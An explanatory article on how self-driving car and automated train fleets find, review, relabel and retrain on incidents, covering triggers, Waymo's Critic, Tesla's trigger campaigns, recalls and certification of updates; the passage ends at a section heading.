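# Learning from incidents across a fleet: how self-driving vehicles and trains update their classifiers, and how the updates are kept safe

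## What it means for a fleet to learn from its incidents

Engineers train and test the software in a self-driving car or automated train before it carries passengers, but the vehicle eventually meets something this preparation did not cover. Fleet learning is the practice of taking such an event from one vehicle, working out what the software got wrong, correcting it and sending the new version to the whole fleet. A fleet is all the vehicles or trains that run the same software under one operator or manufacturer. Useful events include both crashes and less serious errors, such as a sudden stop for no reason.

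A fleet's learning happens outside the car that had the incident. That car uploads a recording and keeps driving with the same software. People and computers elsewhere use the recording to change the software, and the car later receives the new version along with the rest of the fleet, including cars in other cities that never encountered the problem.

Developers expect to keep working on a classifier after launch. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) explains why for trains, and the same reasons apply to cars. Engineers write conventional software to be correct in every corner case, but a machine-learning model is trained on a data set, and no data set contains every corner case. The surroundings and the law also change over the years.

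Operators narrow the problem by fixing an operational design domain (ODD), the stated places, speeds, weather and hours in which the system may drive itself. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the International Transport Forum, the intergovernmental body for transport policy, mostly reserves the term "automated vehicle" for vehicles that need no human intervention inside such a domain. An ODD of "city streets, up to 60 km/h, no snow" excludes blizzards but not the unusual machines that a city council owns. A novel case is a logged situation that the training data and the ODD covered too thinly or not at all, and it can occur on an ordinary street in good weather.

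### What the classifier does

Driving software turns sensor readings into vehicle movement in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect an object. A classifier, a learned component, assigns it to a category, such as "school bus, lights flashing" or "obstacle on track". A prediction stage estimates where the object will go next, and a planning stage chooses a path and a speed. The category matters mostly because the prediction depends on it. Parked cars stay put and cyclists move along the road, so a wrong category produces a wrong forecast, and the planner then picks a path that would have been sensible if the forecast had been right.

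On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The official report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the last seconds. Radar detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, and lidar soon after. But the software could not label anyone a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, so for five seconds it switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along the next lane in the car's direction and that an unknown object would stay still, so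 none of these labels produced a forecast of a person crossing. Each switch also made the software treat her as a new object, so it could not use the record of her earlier movement.

Current systems no longer have such distinct stages. The robotaxi company Waymo describes its own system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One large network combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects with their attributes, along with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that carry information nobody has named. A second network uses all of this to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Waymo says the explicit objects and attributes make that check possible, which suggests that a wrong category could cause errors in both the path and the check.

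The US carmaker Rivian goes further and trains a single model to turn raw sensor input into a trajectory, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). In such a system, a reviewer may have no way to see where something was misclassified, and has to work backwards from the bad trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) criticises pure end-to-end designs for roughly this reason. Waymo has an interest in defending its own design, but the criticism seems right when the aim is to correct a specific mistake.

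### The loop, with a road sweeper

The work runs in a fixed order: log, select, review, relabel, retrain, test, release, monitor. In an invented example, a self-driving car encounters a road sweeper of a type missing from its training data. The sweeper is boxy and moving along the kerb at walking pace, so the classifier labels it a parked car. The car therefore predicts that the sweeper will stay where it is and plans a path that passes close by. When the sweeper swings out around a builder's skip, the car brakes hard and stops half a metre short of it.

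The car has logged the sensor data, the label, the forecast and the planned path for this event. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) points out that driving logs are very uneven in value, with common scenes massively over-represented and rare or dangerous ones sparse. Storing and transmitting everything is also expensive, so a trigger, which is a rule or model that marks a stretch of log for keeping, has to pick out the event. Here the hard braking is enough to activate it. Rivian's cars carry a recorder that uploads only selected events. Waymo uses a model called the Critic to search its logs for poor driving.

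A reviewer working away from the vehicle can see in the later frames that the "parked car" drives off. In a step called relabelling, the reviewer changes the label to "road sweeper, working" for the whole recording. This includes the early seconds, when the machine barely moved, because that is when the software needed the right answer. A careful team also searches the logs of other cars that passed sweepers without incident, since they may contain the same unnoticed error.

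Engineers then retrain the classifier on the old data plus the corrected examples, and test it. The new version should recognise sweepers in recordings not used in training, and it should still recognise parked cars. If it now labels every van at the kerb a working vehicle, the fleet will queue behind empty vans across the city. Engineers call this a regression, which is a case that the earlier software handled correctly and the updated software gets wrong.

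Before the new version controls a vehicle, the operator can run it in shadow mode. It receives live sensor data on ordinary trips and produces labels and plans while the old version keeps control, and engineers compare the two afterwards. The operator usually releases the new version as an over-the-air update, which vehicles download wirelessly. A cautious operator sends it to a small part of the fleet first. Monitoring then starts the loop again, perhaps when a vehicle encounters a sweeper of a different make in another city.

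In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Qualcomm call this arrangement a data flywheel, and they count Tesla's and Waymo's systems among the examples. They say the continuous loop progressively improves both the model and the data set.

Retraining can also make a model worse. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports this for a driving model, AutoVLA, after extra open-loop training, in which the surrounding traffic moves as recorded whatever the car does. In a closed-loop test, where the traffic reacts to the car, the retrained model's pedestrian collision rate rose from 0.356 to 0.749, and its share of safe passages fell from 0.595 to 0.227. Further training in the closed loop brought collisions down to 0.123 and safe passages up to 0.785, both better than the original model.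 These are simulated conflict scenarios, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The direction of the change matters more, because a team that had tested only against recordings could have released the worse model without knowing it.

Unlike the loop in the sweeper story, Waymo's can correct the car's behaviour as well as its classification of the object. After the Critic flags an event, Waymo generates better alternative behaviour for that situation and trains on it. The Critic then checks the fix in simulation, and Waymo deploys it only after confirming the "absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework.

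This account comes from Waymo itself, which is a reason to read it with some caution. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) links the account's publication to recent incidents in which pets had died and calls it an attempt to build trust. Waymo warns that without a strong Critic the driving software would be "grading its own homework", yet it builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from one underlying model. It adapts that model separately to each task, which may be enough to keep the Critic independent. But if the driving software and the Critic both misclassified the sweeper as a parked car, the log would still show the hard braking but might not show the reason for it. Neither account gives figures on how often the two share an error.

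### Why the vehicles do not learn as they drive

In principle, the car could have adjusted its own classifier a second after the sweeper moved, which would have made it safer to pass every other sweeper it met that morning. Operators of safety-related systems normally avoid this, mainly because the test results would no longer apply to the software in use. After a month of such adjustments, each car in a fleet of a thousand would be running a slightly different program from the one that was tested.

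*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released language model keep learning is that it loses its certification, and that computing time matters less. Test reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of model parameters, so they no longer apply once those parameters change. The same reasoning applies to a driving classifier, where more depends on certification.

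Engineers also can't assume that a small, well-meant change will have small effects. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites extensive evidence that even benign updates can do severe damage, notably catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys older abilities. The paper concludes that without a guarantee worked out in advance, an updated model needs complete re-evaluation before safety-critical use. It proposes computing a region of parameter values within which a guarantee holds. However, a region containing only the old parameters is also valid, and it allows no update.

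Offline updating in numbered versions avoids most of this. Engineers can test version 12 knowing that it won't change afterward. If it turns out to have a fault, the operator knows which vehicles carry it and can return them to version 11. If a car has been updating its own classifier for months, the operator can only return it to the version it left the factory with.

Regulators have moved in the same direction, mostly through discussion so far at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the talks on international vehicle rules. UNECE's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) records a parts-industry expert telling a working party that regulators had yet to deal with learning on the individual vehicle, as opposed to the fleet. UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that an expert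 from the UN's telecommunications agency told the same working party that software using AI would need to be "frozen and tested" before deployment. The carmakers' representative agreed that new versions of approval-relevant AI software should go through approval first, while the US delegate questioned the need to regulate AI at all. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommended that updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. It is a guidance document, and the delegates had dropped the word "resolution" from its title.

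A car with frozen software can still follow the sweeper's movement from second to second, or load a new map, without changing anything it learned in training. *DriveFoundry* (2026), which describes a driving model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, separates offline iteration, which improves what the model can do, from online inference, which uses computation to make the current decision.

The drawback is that the rest of the fleet keeps labelling such sweepers as parked cars from the near miss until the release. In the meantime, the operator can shrink the ODD, for instance by keeping cars off certain streets during sweeping hours, but that works only when the hazard follows a schedule.

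### One correction, and one mistake, for everyone

If a fleet operator responds well to a near miss with a sweeper, every car in the fleet benefits, including those that have never encountered a sweeper, whereas a human driver's near miss makes only that driver more careful. This is the strongest argument for fleet learning, but the correction reaches only cars that run the operator's software, not a competitor's. The International Transport Forum wants formal arrangements, modelled on aviation's, under which all companies learn from a safety incident.

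An update also copies errors to every car. Suppose the reviewer, working in a hurry, also labels some refuse lorries as sweepers. The new version then forecasts that the lorry will crawl steadily along the kerb, and plans a path close to it, where a worker is about to step down from the back. Every car in the fleet now makes this mistake, whereas human drivers do not all start making the same mistake at the same time. The International Transport Forum notes that a software update can lead to a cluster of "common cause" crashes, which nobody would predict under the usual assumption that failures are random and independent. A good safety record under the previous version gives little assurance that an update won't cause such a cluster.

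Some operators therefore treat an update almost as a new product. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the same kind of analysis to safety-relevant software updates as it did to its first launch, using twelve acceptance criteria. Waymo chose these criteria itself and also decides whether it has met them.

### Roads and railways

Railways describe how automated a train is by its Grade of Automation (GoA). At GoA 0, a driver runs the train on sight. GoA 1 adds automatic protection against errors such as passing a stop signal. At GoA 2, the train drives itself between stations while a driver in the cab watches the track and can take over. GoA 3 removes the driver but keeps an attendant on board, and at GoA 4 the train needs no staff on board for driving.

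The first automated metro projects date from the 1960s. These trains run in tunnels or behind barriers, so they have little need to recognise what is on the track. A GoA 4 train needs a classifier when it runs on open line without that protection. In 2023, Zeller and colleagues, all at Siemens, described the safety problem there as still unsolved in general. Their proposed loop is much like the one for cars. Engineers test the model alone, then in simulation, then on the real hardware, and then on the track, first in shadow mode and afterwards in an "operative mode" in which the new software controls the train. An independent assessor reviews the whole safety argument before release. In service, the train monitors for novel situations and can switch to a safe state when it meets one.

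Railway software has traditionally changed more slowly than car software, only every several months or years after release, because reassessment takes so long. Zeller and colleagues would like to shorten the wait, but how an assessor could reuse earlier results when only part of a system has changed is on their list of open problems. Until that is solved, relabelling one obstacle could require nearly as much assessment as a new train. Railways also have a reason to be cautious. Participants at the International Transport Forum's expert meeting observed that trains have a simpler environment than cars but that a single failure could be far more severe, so the tolerance for errors may be lower.

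The technology does not require such long intervals between updates for road vehicles. An operator that owns its cars, runs its own safety review and sends software over the air can release new versions within weeks of each other, at least where the law does not require outside approval first. A railway that finds a fault in its obstacle detection may have to keep using the old version for a year, and must decide whether to run trains more slowly on the affected stretch or put a driver back in the cab.

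## Finding the cases worth reviewing

A large fleet records far more driving than people can watch. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, says the company's cars produce the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. That is about 4.4 million hours, which would take some 550,000 people working eight-hour shifts to watch. They would learn nothing from most of it. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, said that less than 1% of the driving data her fleet collects is helpful (Tech Brew, 2026).

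Triggers make the first selection of cases to review. Some run on the vehicle, where they have to pick out a moment before the recorder overwrites it. Others run in the data centre on uploaded logs, where engineers can use much larger models and search the same logs again when they have a new question. Missing a real error does more harm than wasting a reviewer's time on ordinary driving, because nobody learns that the error happened.

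### Signs of doubt in the software

The simplest trigger for review is low confidence. A classifier gives every category a score, usually scaled so that the scores add up to 1, and picks the category with the highest score. If "parked car" gets 0.48 and "working vehicle" gets 0.45, someone should probably look at the clip. This works for objects that resemble two known things, but less well for an object with no category of its own, because the scores still have to add up to 1 and one wrong category may get nearly all of the total.

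Low confidence can also keep an object out of the log. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, describes a model whose detection confidence falls when a hazard has an odd shape, has low contrast or is partly hidden. Driving software commonly discards detections below some confidence threshold, so a trigger that checks only logged objects will miss any hazard discarded this way.

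Disagreement triggers compare outputs that should match, such as those from a camera and a radar, or from several separately trained models (an ensemble). If lidar detects something solid where the camera model reports empty road, the clip is worth keeping. The comparison misses an error when all the outputs share it, which is likely if the models learned from the same wrongly labelled examples.

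How engineers calculate disagreement also matters. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble in which each model predicts what will happen next and attaches a margin of error. It treats the average of those margins as the system's uncertainty. As written, the formula gives a low value when every model has a narrow margin but the predictions conflict, even though detecting such conflicts is a main reason to use an ensemble. Measuring the spread between the predictions would reveal these conflicts.

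An out-of-distribution score measures how much a situation differs from the training data. One method compares the scene's embedding with those of the training scenes and flags the scene if even the nearest one is far away. Hu and colleagues use prediction error. Their system predicts the next state of the scene, and its novelty score C is the distance between the predicted and actual states.

They use the novelty score to set how readily the car hands control to an expert, which may be a person or a simpler program. The system calculates a risk signal, F = βc + (1 − β)σ, where c is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ is the uncertainty, and β sets the weight of each. The expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold τ, and τ falls as novelty rises:

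τ = τmax − ρ(C) × (τmax − τmin)

Here ρ(C) is the novelty score rescaled against recent values. In an invented example, c = 0.2, σ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so F = 0.4, and τ can range from 0.3 to 0.6. On a familiar street with ρ = 0.2, F is below the threshold of 0.54, so the car continues. On an unfamiliar street with ρ = 0.9, F is above the threshold of 0.33, so the expert takes over and the system keeps the takeover as training material. Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations with this method, but they tested it only in simulations, on logged driving scenarios and on a small ground robot, not on a passenger car in traffic.

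A more basic weakness of out-of-distribution scores is that they measure how unusual a scene is, which doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Ed Olson, who runs the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Hardly any training set contains one, but a car will usually do fine if it treats the person as an ordinary pedestrian. By contrast, Waymo's cars have had trouble with school buses, which are common.

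Operators can use requests to remote staff as triggers with almost no extra work. When a driverless car cannot work out how to proceed, it may stop and contact a person, whose answer also serves as a provisional label. But the car does this only if its software detects a difficulty, and Hu and colleagues say that most learned driving policies cannot reliably detect when a situation exceeds their competence. A week with few requests is therefore weak evidence that the classifier was right.

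### The confident error

The road sweeper from the earlier example might not set off any of the triggers described so far. The classifier might score "parked car" at 0.98, and a second model trained on the same data would probably give it the same label. The scene looks like thousands of others with parked cars in them, and the self-driving car has no reason to contact anyone. Raising the threshold for the confidence trigger doesn't help much, because a rule that flags a score of 0.98 also flags most of the real parked cars in the city.

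Finding such an error takes evidence from outside the classifier. Often that evidence comes a few seconds later, when the "parked car" drives off. Motional's *Mining For Scenarios To Help Better Train Our AVs* (2022) describes how to search for these errors automatically. A powerful offline perception system reprocesses the recording and reconstructs each object's path. Software then compares those paths with the forecasts the car made on the road and stores the errors in distance and heading, which engineers can search. It also lists objects that the car missed. Even if the offline system also called the sweeper a car, the forecast would still be wrong by several metres, enough to flag the clip.

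Motional's engineers also search for hard braking, swerving and takeovers by a safety driver as evidence of errors. These triggers reveal an error only if it has a visible consequence. Most cars that mistake a sweeper for a parked car have enough room to pass it without incident, and a car that fails to notice that a traffic rule applies may drive smoothly past a school bus with its lights flashing. The triggers also produce false alarms, because drivers sometimes take over just to park.

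Takeovers also require a driver, so driverless robotaxis and GoA 4 trains produce none. An operator therefore loses one of its best sources of outside evidence when it starts to rely completely on the software.

Reports from passengers, residents, police and other road users can fill some of the gap, as can the crash reports that the law requires. For example, stop-arm cameras on school buses in Austin recorded Waymo's cars passing illegally. These reports are useful because they don't depend on the car having detected anything. But people can't report near misses they didn't notice, and reports arrive late. A complaint usually gives a street and a rough time, which someone has to match to a log that the operator may already have deleted.

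### Tesla's trigger campaigns

The best-documented use of triggers on customers' cars is Tesla's, which Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, described in 2021 at a workshop at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Tesla used the triggers to build a data set for judging distance and speed from cameras alone. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* reports 221 triggers, all written by hand. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), some detected disagreement between cameras, or between camera and radar, and others detected situations that the engineers expected to be difficult, such as tunnel exits and cars with objects on top.

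Tesla installed the new network on customers' cars in shadow mode and compared its output with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. Engineers adjusted the triggers, turned wrong predictions into unit tests (small checks that every later version must pass), added similar examples to the data set, and retrained the network. They repeated this process seven times, and the triggers took four months to develop. The resulting data set contained a million ten-second videos and six billion labelled objects, and took up 1.5 petabytes. The videos total about 2,800 hours, less than a thousandth of the driving that Elluswamy says the fleet now does in a day.

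When someone at the workshop asked whether software could write the triggers, Karpathy was doubtful. He said the difficulty of tunnels is "something semantic that you as a person have to intuit". The campaign's coverage therefore depended partly on what the engineers thought of. The disagreement triggers depended less on this, but Tesla had begun to ship cars without radar, and those cars cannot produce a disagreement between camera and radar.

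*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent Tesla filed in 2019, explains how a targeted search could work, using tunnel exits as an example. Engineers collect perhaps a few hundred pictures, some with tunnel exits and some without, and train a small trigger classifier on them. The classifier's input is the output of an intermediate layer in the driving network, which the car already calculates, so it adds little computation. Cars download the classifier without any change to their driving software. When its score passes a threshold and other conditions are met (for instance, on location, vehicle type or a recent disengagement), the car saves and uploads the sensor data.

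According to the patent, a search for cobblestone roads could begin to gather images within minutes. The patent shows what Tesla wanted to protect, which may differ from what its cars do. A campaign to collect stop signs did bring the company tens of thousands of new examples, according to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*. One weakness of the design is that the layer that feeds the trigger may no longer contain the difference between a sweeper and a van if the driving network has learned to ignore it.

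Tesla has published less about its current triggers. Its *Data Provision Disclosure* lists collisions and software failures among the events that generate data. It also describes "Fleet Learning" video clips, which cars collect only in limited scenarios and only if the owner has opted in. Elluswamy has described data pipelines that select the most valuable samples. It is unclear how many hand-written triggers remain.

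Other companies have moved away from hand-written rules. Motional found that the rules become brittle as they accumulate and discard any information nobody thought to define. Its replacement, Omnitag, is a learned system that searches audio, video and lidar. Mobileye's Meteor automates more of the investigation, as does AIDE, a research data engine. Meteor finds a failure in the logs, generates a hypothesis about the cause (for example, that the model under-ranks small objects that blend into the road) and searches for similar clips to test it. Mobileye designed it to look for recurring failures and set aside freak combinations of events. That makes sense for training, because a model learns little from one example, but a person still has to review one-off crashes. Mobileye gives no figures for how often Meteor's hypotheses are right.

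### Waymo's Critic

Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of good human driving. Its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage, so most of its logs contain no human driving that could reveal the software's mistakes. Waymo has to rely on the Critic to find some of those mistakes instead.

Waymo trains a large "teacher" version of the Critic, which is too big to run over hundreds of millions of miles. It then trains a smaller "student" to reproduce the teacher's judgements, a technique called distillation, and runs the student on the logs. Waymo says the Critic examines the millions of miles its cars drive each week and tens of billions more in simulation. It looks for breaches of safety and traffic law, and for smaller faults such as uncomfortable braking or a jerky turn.

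The Critic's output goes into two training processes. In what Waymo calls the inner learning loop, the driving software practises in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties. The outer learning loop, described earlier, starts when the Critic flags an event in real driving.

The Critic assesses the driving, so it can flag a confident error that no uncertainty score would reveal, but only if the error led to bad driving. If the car labels a sweeper as a parked car and passes it with a metre to spare, the Critic may find nothing to flag. The Critic also cannot flag a car for passing a school bus if it makes the same mistake about the bus as the driving software. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities to find problems, and that feedback may be the only signal of errors that the Driver and the Critic share.

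### What a week of review costs

Suppose a fleet drives 3 million km a week and meets a certain hazard once every 100,000 km, or 30 times a week. A trigger that catches 80% of these cases finds 24 and misses six. It also raises one false alarm every 1,000 km, or 3,000 a week. Reviewers therefore receive 3,024 clips, of which about 0.8% show the hazard. This share is called the trigger's precision. At two minutes a clip, the review takes about 101 hours.

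Almost all the work comes from false alarms. The operator could therefore run a larger offline model over the flagged clips before anyone watches them. If that model removes 90% of the false alarms and wrongly discards two of the real cases, the week looks like this:

| | Trigger alone | Trigger and offline filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real cases that reviewers see | 24 | 22 |
| False alarms that reviewers see | 3,000 | 300 |
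| Precision | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| Review time | 101 hours | 11 hours |
| Cases that nobody sees | 6 | 8 |

The filter saves more than two full-time jobs' worth of work but misses two cases a week. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the hazard. It obviously is for an awkward stop, but probably not for a child behind a school bus, at least until the operator has collected enough examples to fix the problem.

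The operator needs a different kind of trigger to find the unseen cases. A second trigger that also catches 80%, and whose misses are unrelated to the first's, would find about five of the missing six. If both triggers depend on the classifier reporting low confidence, the second may find none of them, because all six could be errors made with high confidence.

The 80% is also hard to measure, since it requires a count of cases that the trigger missed. At an average driving speed of 30 km/h, a random 1% of the week's driving would take 1,000 hours to watch and would contain 0.3 cases on average. A quicker method is to check how many of the cases reported by other means were also flagged by the trigger. If passengers and police reported ten encounters with the hazard and the trigger had already flagged eight of them, 80% is a reasonable first estimate. It is probably too high, because people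 tend to report dramatic events, which are also the easiest for a trigger to catch.

Olson doubts that collecting edge cases until the fleet has seen everything will work. He told Tech Brew that there are so many kinds of rare events that cars keep encountering new ones, and that he would rather build software that can reason about unfamiliar situations. He is surely right that no fleet will collect every edge case. But operators also need triggers to find common situations that their software handles badly, and they can't locate those just by improving the software's reasoning.

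### What to keep with the clip

A clip is of little use if engineers can't work out why the car acted as it did. They need the raw sensor data so that a reviewer can see what was there and a later version of the software can run on the same input. They also need the car's outputs at the time: its labels and scores, its forecasts and its planned path. With these they can check whether the classifier mislabelled a sweeper, or labelled it correctly but the planner then passed it too closely. Motional's logs contain both kinds of data.

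The software version matters because the fault may already be fixed or may have been introduced by the last update, and the map version because the car may have been following a lane that no longer existed. Karpathy's patent also lists the location, road type, vehicle model, speed, steering and braking, along with the trigger's score. Recording which trigger fired helps later in deciding which triggers are useful enough to justify their false alarms.

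The clip also has to begin early enough to show what led up to the event. A recording of the Uber crash that began at impact would have missed the earlier switching between wrong labels. Vehicles therefore need to keep the most recent data in memory continuously, so that a trigger can save what came before it.

These uploads compete for bandwidth. According to Tesla's disclosure, a Fleet Learning clip is several megabytes, whereas clips in the 2021 data set average about 1.5 gigabytes, labels included. The 3,024 clips in the example would total roughly 15 gigabytes a week at the first size and 4.5 terabytes at the second. The patent suggests a limit of one capture every 30 minutes, which would save a good deal of data, but a car that met two sweepers on the same street would miss the second. In a patent claim published by the US patent office (USPTO, 2025), the fleet's server sends each trigger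 with a priority that determines what the vehicle transmits first. Tesla also warns that battery power and connectivity can limit a recording, which may then miss part of an event. Places with poor reception could therefore be under-represented.

Privacy is also a reason to keep video only briefly, because it shows pedestrians who, unlike the vehicle's owner, cannot opt in to sharing it. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* says that the company does not link camera data from the vehicles it uses to test its sensors to other data that would identify people, and that these vehicles cannot recognise faces. Tesla also says it keeps customers' data only as long as necessary for a purpose. Deleting video soon protects passers-by, but if a complaint arrives after two months, the recording may be gone. An operator can reduce this conflict by keeping a small record of every trip for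 longer than the video, though a list of places and times can also identify people.

### Keeping some of the successes

Triggers fill the archive with failures, which is useful for training. Motional points out that one strange three-wheeler can add far more to a training set than another ordinary saloon car. Mobileye's *Driving the long tail* argues that mining rare events makes training more efficient than adding more of the same data does.

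An archive that contains only failures is misleading. If every clip of a boxy vehicle at the kerb shows a sweeper about to swing out, a classifier trained on them may learn that all boxy vehicles at the kerb are sweepers. It also needs clips of delivery vans that stayed parked, preferably including some on the same streets in the same light. The archive also reflects the faults of the version that was driving when the triggers fired. Situations that version 11 handled well rarely appear in it, so engineers who test version 12 only on the archive could miss any of those that version 12 gets wrong.

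An operator also cannot calculate a rate from failures alone. *Scaling world understanding for autonomous systems without equivalent cost scaling* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues at General Motors, 2026) lists risk assessment among the uses of mined scenarios. But 24 clips of bad encounters with sweepers could come from 30 encounters or from 30,000, and the risk would be very different. An operator can find the total by counting every encounter, even when it keeps no video, and by saving a small random sample of uneventful driving at a known rate. If it saves one uneventful encounter in a thousand and ends up with 30, the fleet probably passed about 30,000 sweepers without trouble.

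## Reviewing a case and correcting its label

A reviewer who receives a flagged clip knows that something may have gone wrong, but usually not what. Correcting a wrong label and sending the clip off for retraining fixes the problem only if that label caused the bad driving. Otherwise the team spends weeks on an update that leaves the fault in place.

### Finding the stage that failed

The reviewer starts by replaying the log, with the sensor data next to the car's labels, forecasts and planned paths. The aim is to find the earliest moment at which the software's output no longer matched what was on the street, because later errors may simply follow from that one. In the road sweeper example, the mismatch could have started at any of six points:

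| Stage | What the log would show | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing | Little or no data on the sweeper, perhaps because of glare or a dirty lens | Clean, repair or move the sensor |
| Category | Clear data, but the label "parked car" | Relabel and retrain |
| Prediction | The right label, but a forecast that the sweeper would stay still | Retrain the prediction stage on recorded paths |
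| Planning | The right label and forecast, but a path too close to the sweeper | Change the planner |
| Map | A kerb or lane in the wrong place | Correct the map |
| Human adviser | A sensible question from the car and a wrong answer from remote staff | Change the staff's training or what they see on screen |

Engineers can test a suspected category error by changing the label in the log to "road sweeper" and rerunning the prediction and planning stages. If the new path gives the sweeper enough room, the label was probably the cause. If the car still passes too close, relabelling alone won't fix the problem. An end-to-end system may have no label to change, in which case engineers can't run this test.

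Relabelling is the obvious remedy for only one row of the table. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping, so more labelled pictures of floods would probably have helped little. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes a fault in freeway construction zones to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, so the fault may involve two stages of the system. When a remote adviser gave one of Waymo's cars a wrong answer about a school bus, the adviser's answer needed correcting too.

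### The telephone pole

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody. Waymo responded with a recall, the formal process in US law by which a manufacturer reports and fixes a safety defect.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions, all necessary for such a collision. First, the pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. Second, the perception system gave the pole a low damage score. Third, the pole was in the car's intended path. Fourth, nothing else that the car would have avoided was near the pole.

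Waymo does not define "damage score", but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs an estimate like this to drive through a floating plastic bag without braking. Nothing in the filing indicates that the car failed to detect the pole or mistook it for another object. A reviewer who checked only the category might have found the correct label, "pole", and closed the case.

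Waymo updated the software to improve the car's response to poles and similar permanent objects, and updated the map to include a hard road edge near them. The Robot Report says the software change corrected the error that produced the low damage score. Waymo began producing map updates on the day of the crash and installed the new software between 29 May and 3 June. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2024), lists 672 potentially affected vehicles and says Waymo had repaired them all by 6 June, four days before the company filed its report.

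The crash required all four conditions, so either repair might have prevented it, but it still made sense to do both. If Waymo had only added the missing edge in that alley, all 672 cars would have kept the faulty score and could have hit a pole wherever the map had a similar gap. Correcting only the score would have left the cars depending on perception alone where the map could have helped.

The filing's cause field is blank, so it is unclear why the score was low. The training data may have contained wrong labels for wooden poles or too few examples of poles in alleys, or an engineer may have written a bad rule. Correcting old labels would help only in the first case.

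### A wrong label or a missing category

After tracing the fault to the category, the reviewer next checks whether the right category exists. *AutoVDC* (2025) gives an example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, where an annotator labelled a van as a car. KITTI has a "van" category, so the reviewer only has to change the label and check whether the same annotator made the mistake elsewhere.

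*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of the other kind of problem, drawn from interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. One interviewee had worked with a category list from the US that did not include trams. Even careful annotators could not label a tram correctly with that list. They could only call it a bus or a truck, or leave it out, and a second reviewer would have had the same options.

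The sweeper is also missing from the category list. *AIDE* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2024) showed that a team can find some of these gaps automatically. A model writes a detailed caption for each image, and software compares the objects in the caption with the category list and the detector's output. If road sweepers keep appearing in the captions but aren't on the list, the team knows to look for them.

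A sensible rule is to give an unfamiliar object its own category only if the car should predict or do something different from what it does for the nearest existing category. A street sweeper qualifies because it moves along the kerb and swings out around obstacles, but an ordinary van with an unusual paint job does not.

Adding "road sweeper" to the list makes some old labels wrong. The archive contains sweepers labeled "truck" and "parked car", and if these stay in the training set, the classifier learns two answers for the same machine. Similarly, if the team splits "truck" into "road sweeper" and "other truck", a person or a program has to check every old truck label, because the label does not show which kind of truck it was.

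Suppose the archive contains 2 million objects labeled as trucks, and one in 500 is really a sweeper, which makes 4,000 sweepers. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had 11 people each answer one simple question about an object, which took them about 38 seconds in total. At that rate, checking all 2 million objects would take about 21,000 hours. If a large offline model first picks out the 20,000 most likely sweepers, the check takes about 210 hours. But if the model finds only 90% of the sweepers, 400 remain labeled as trucks. These are probably the ones that look most like trucks, and the classifier most needs to learn from them.

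New images need labels for the old categories as well as the new one. If annotators label only the sweepers, training treats the unlabelled cars and pedestrians as background, and the detector learns to ignore them. This is one way a model loses its ability to recognise categories it had already learned. Liang and colleagues reduced this loss by having the existing detector label the known categories in the new images and keeping only its confident labels. Test labels need updating too, because a test that still labels a sweeper as "truck" will count a new classifier's correct answer as an error.

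The team also searches the archive for more examples. Liang and colleagues found that searching with a short text such as "an image containing a trailer" worked better than searching for pictures similar to the original image, because driving scenes vary widely. For example, a search based on a photograph of a sweeper in the rain might mostly return other rainy scenes rather than other sweepers.

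### How often annotators are wrong

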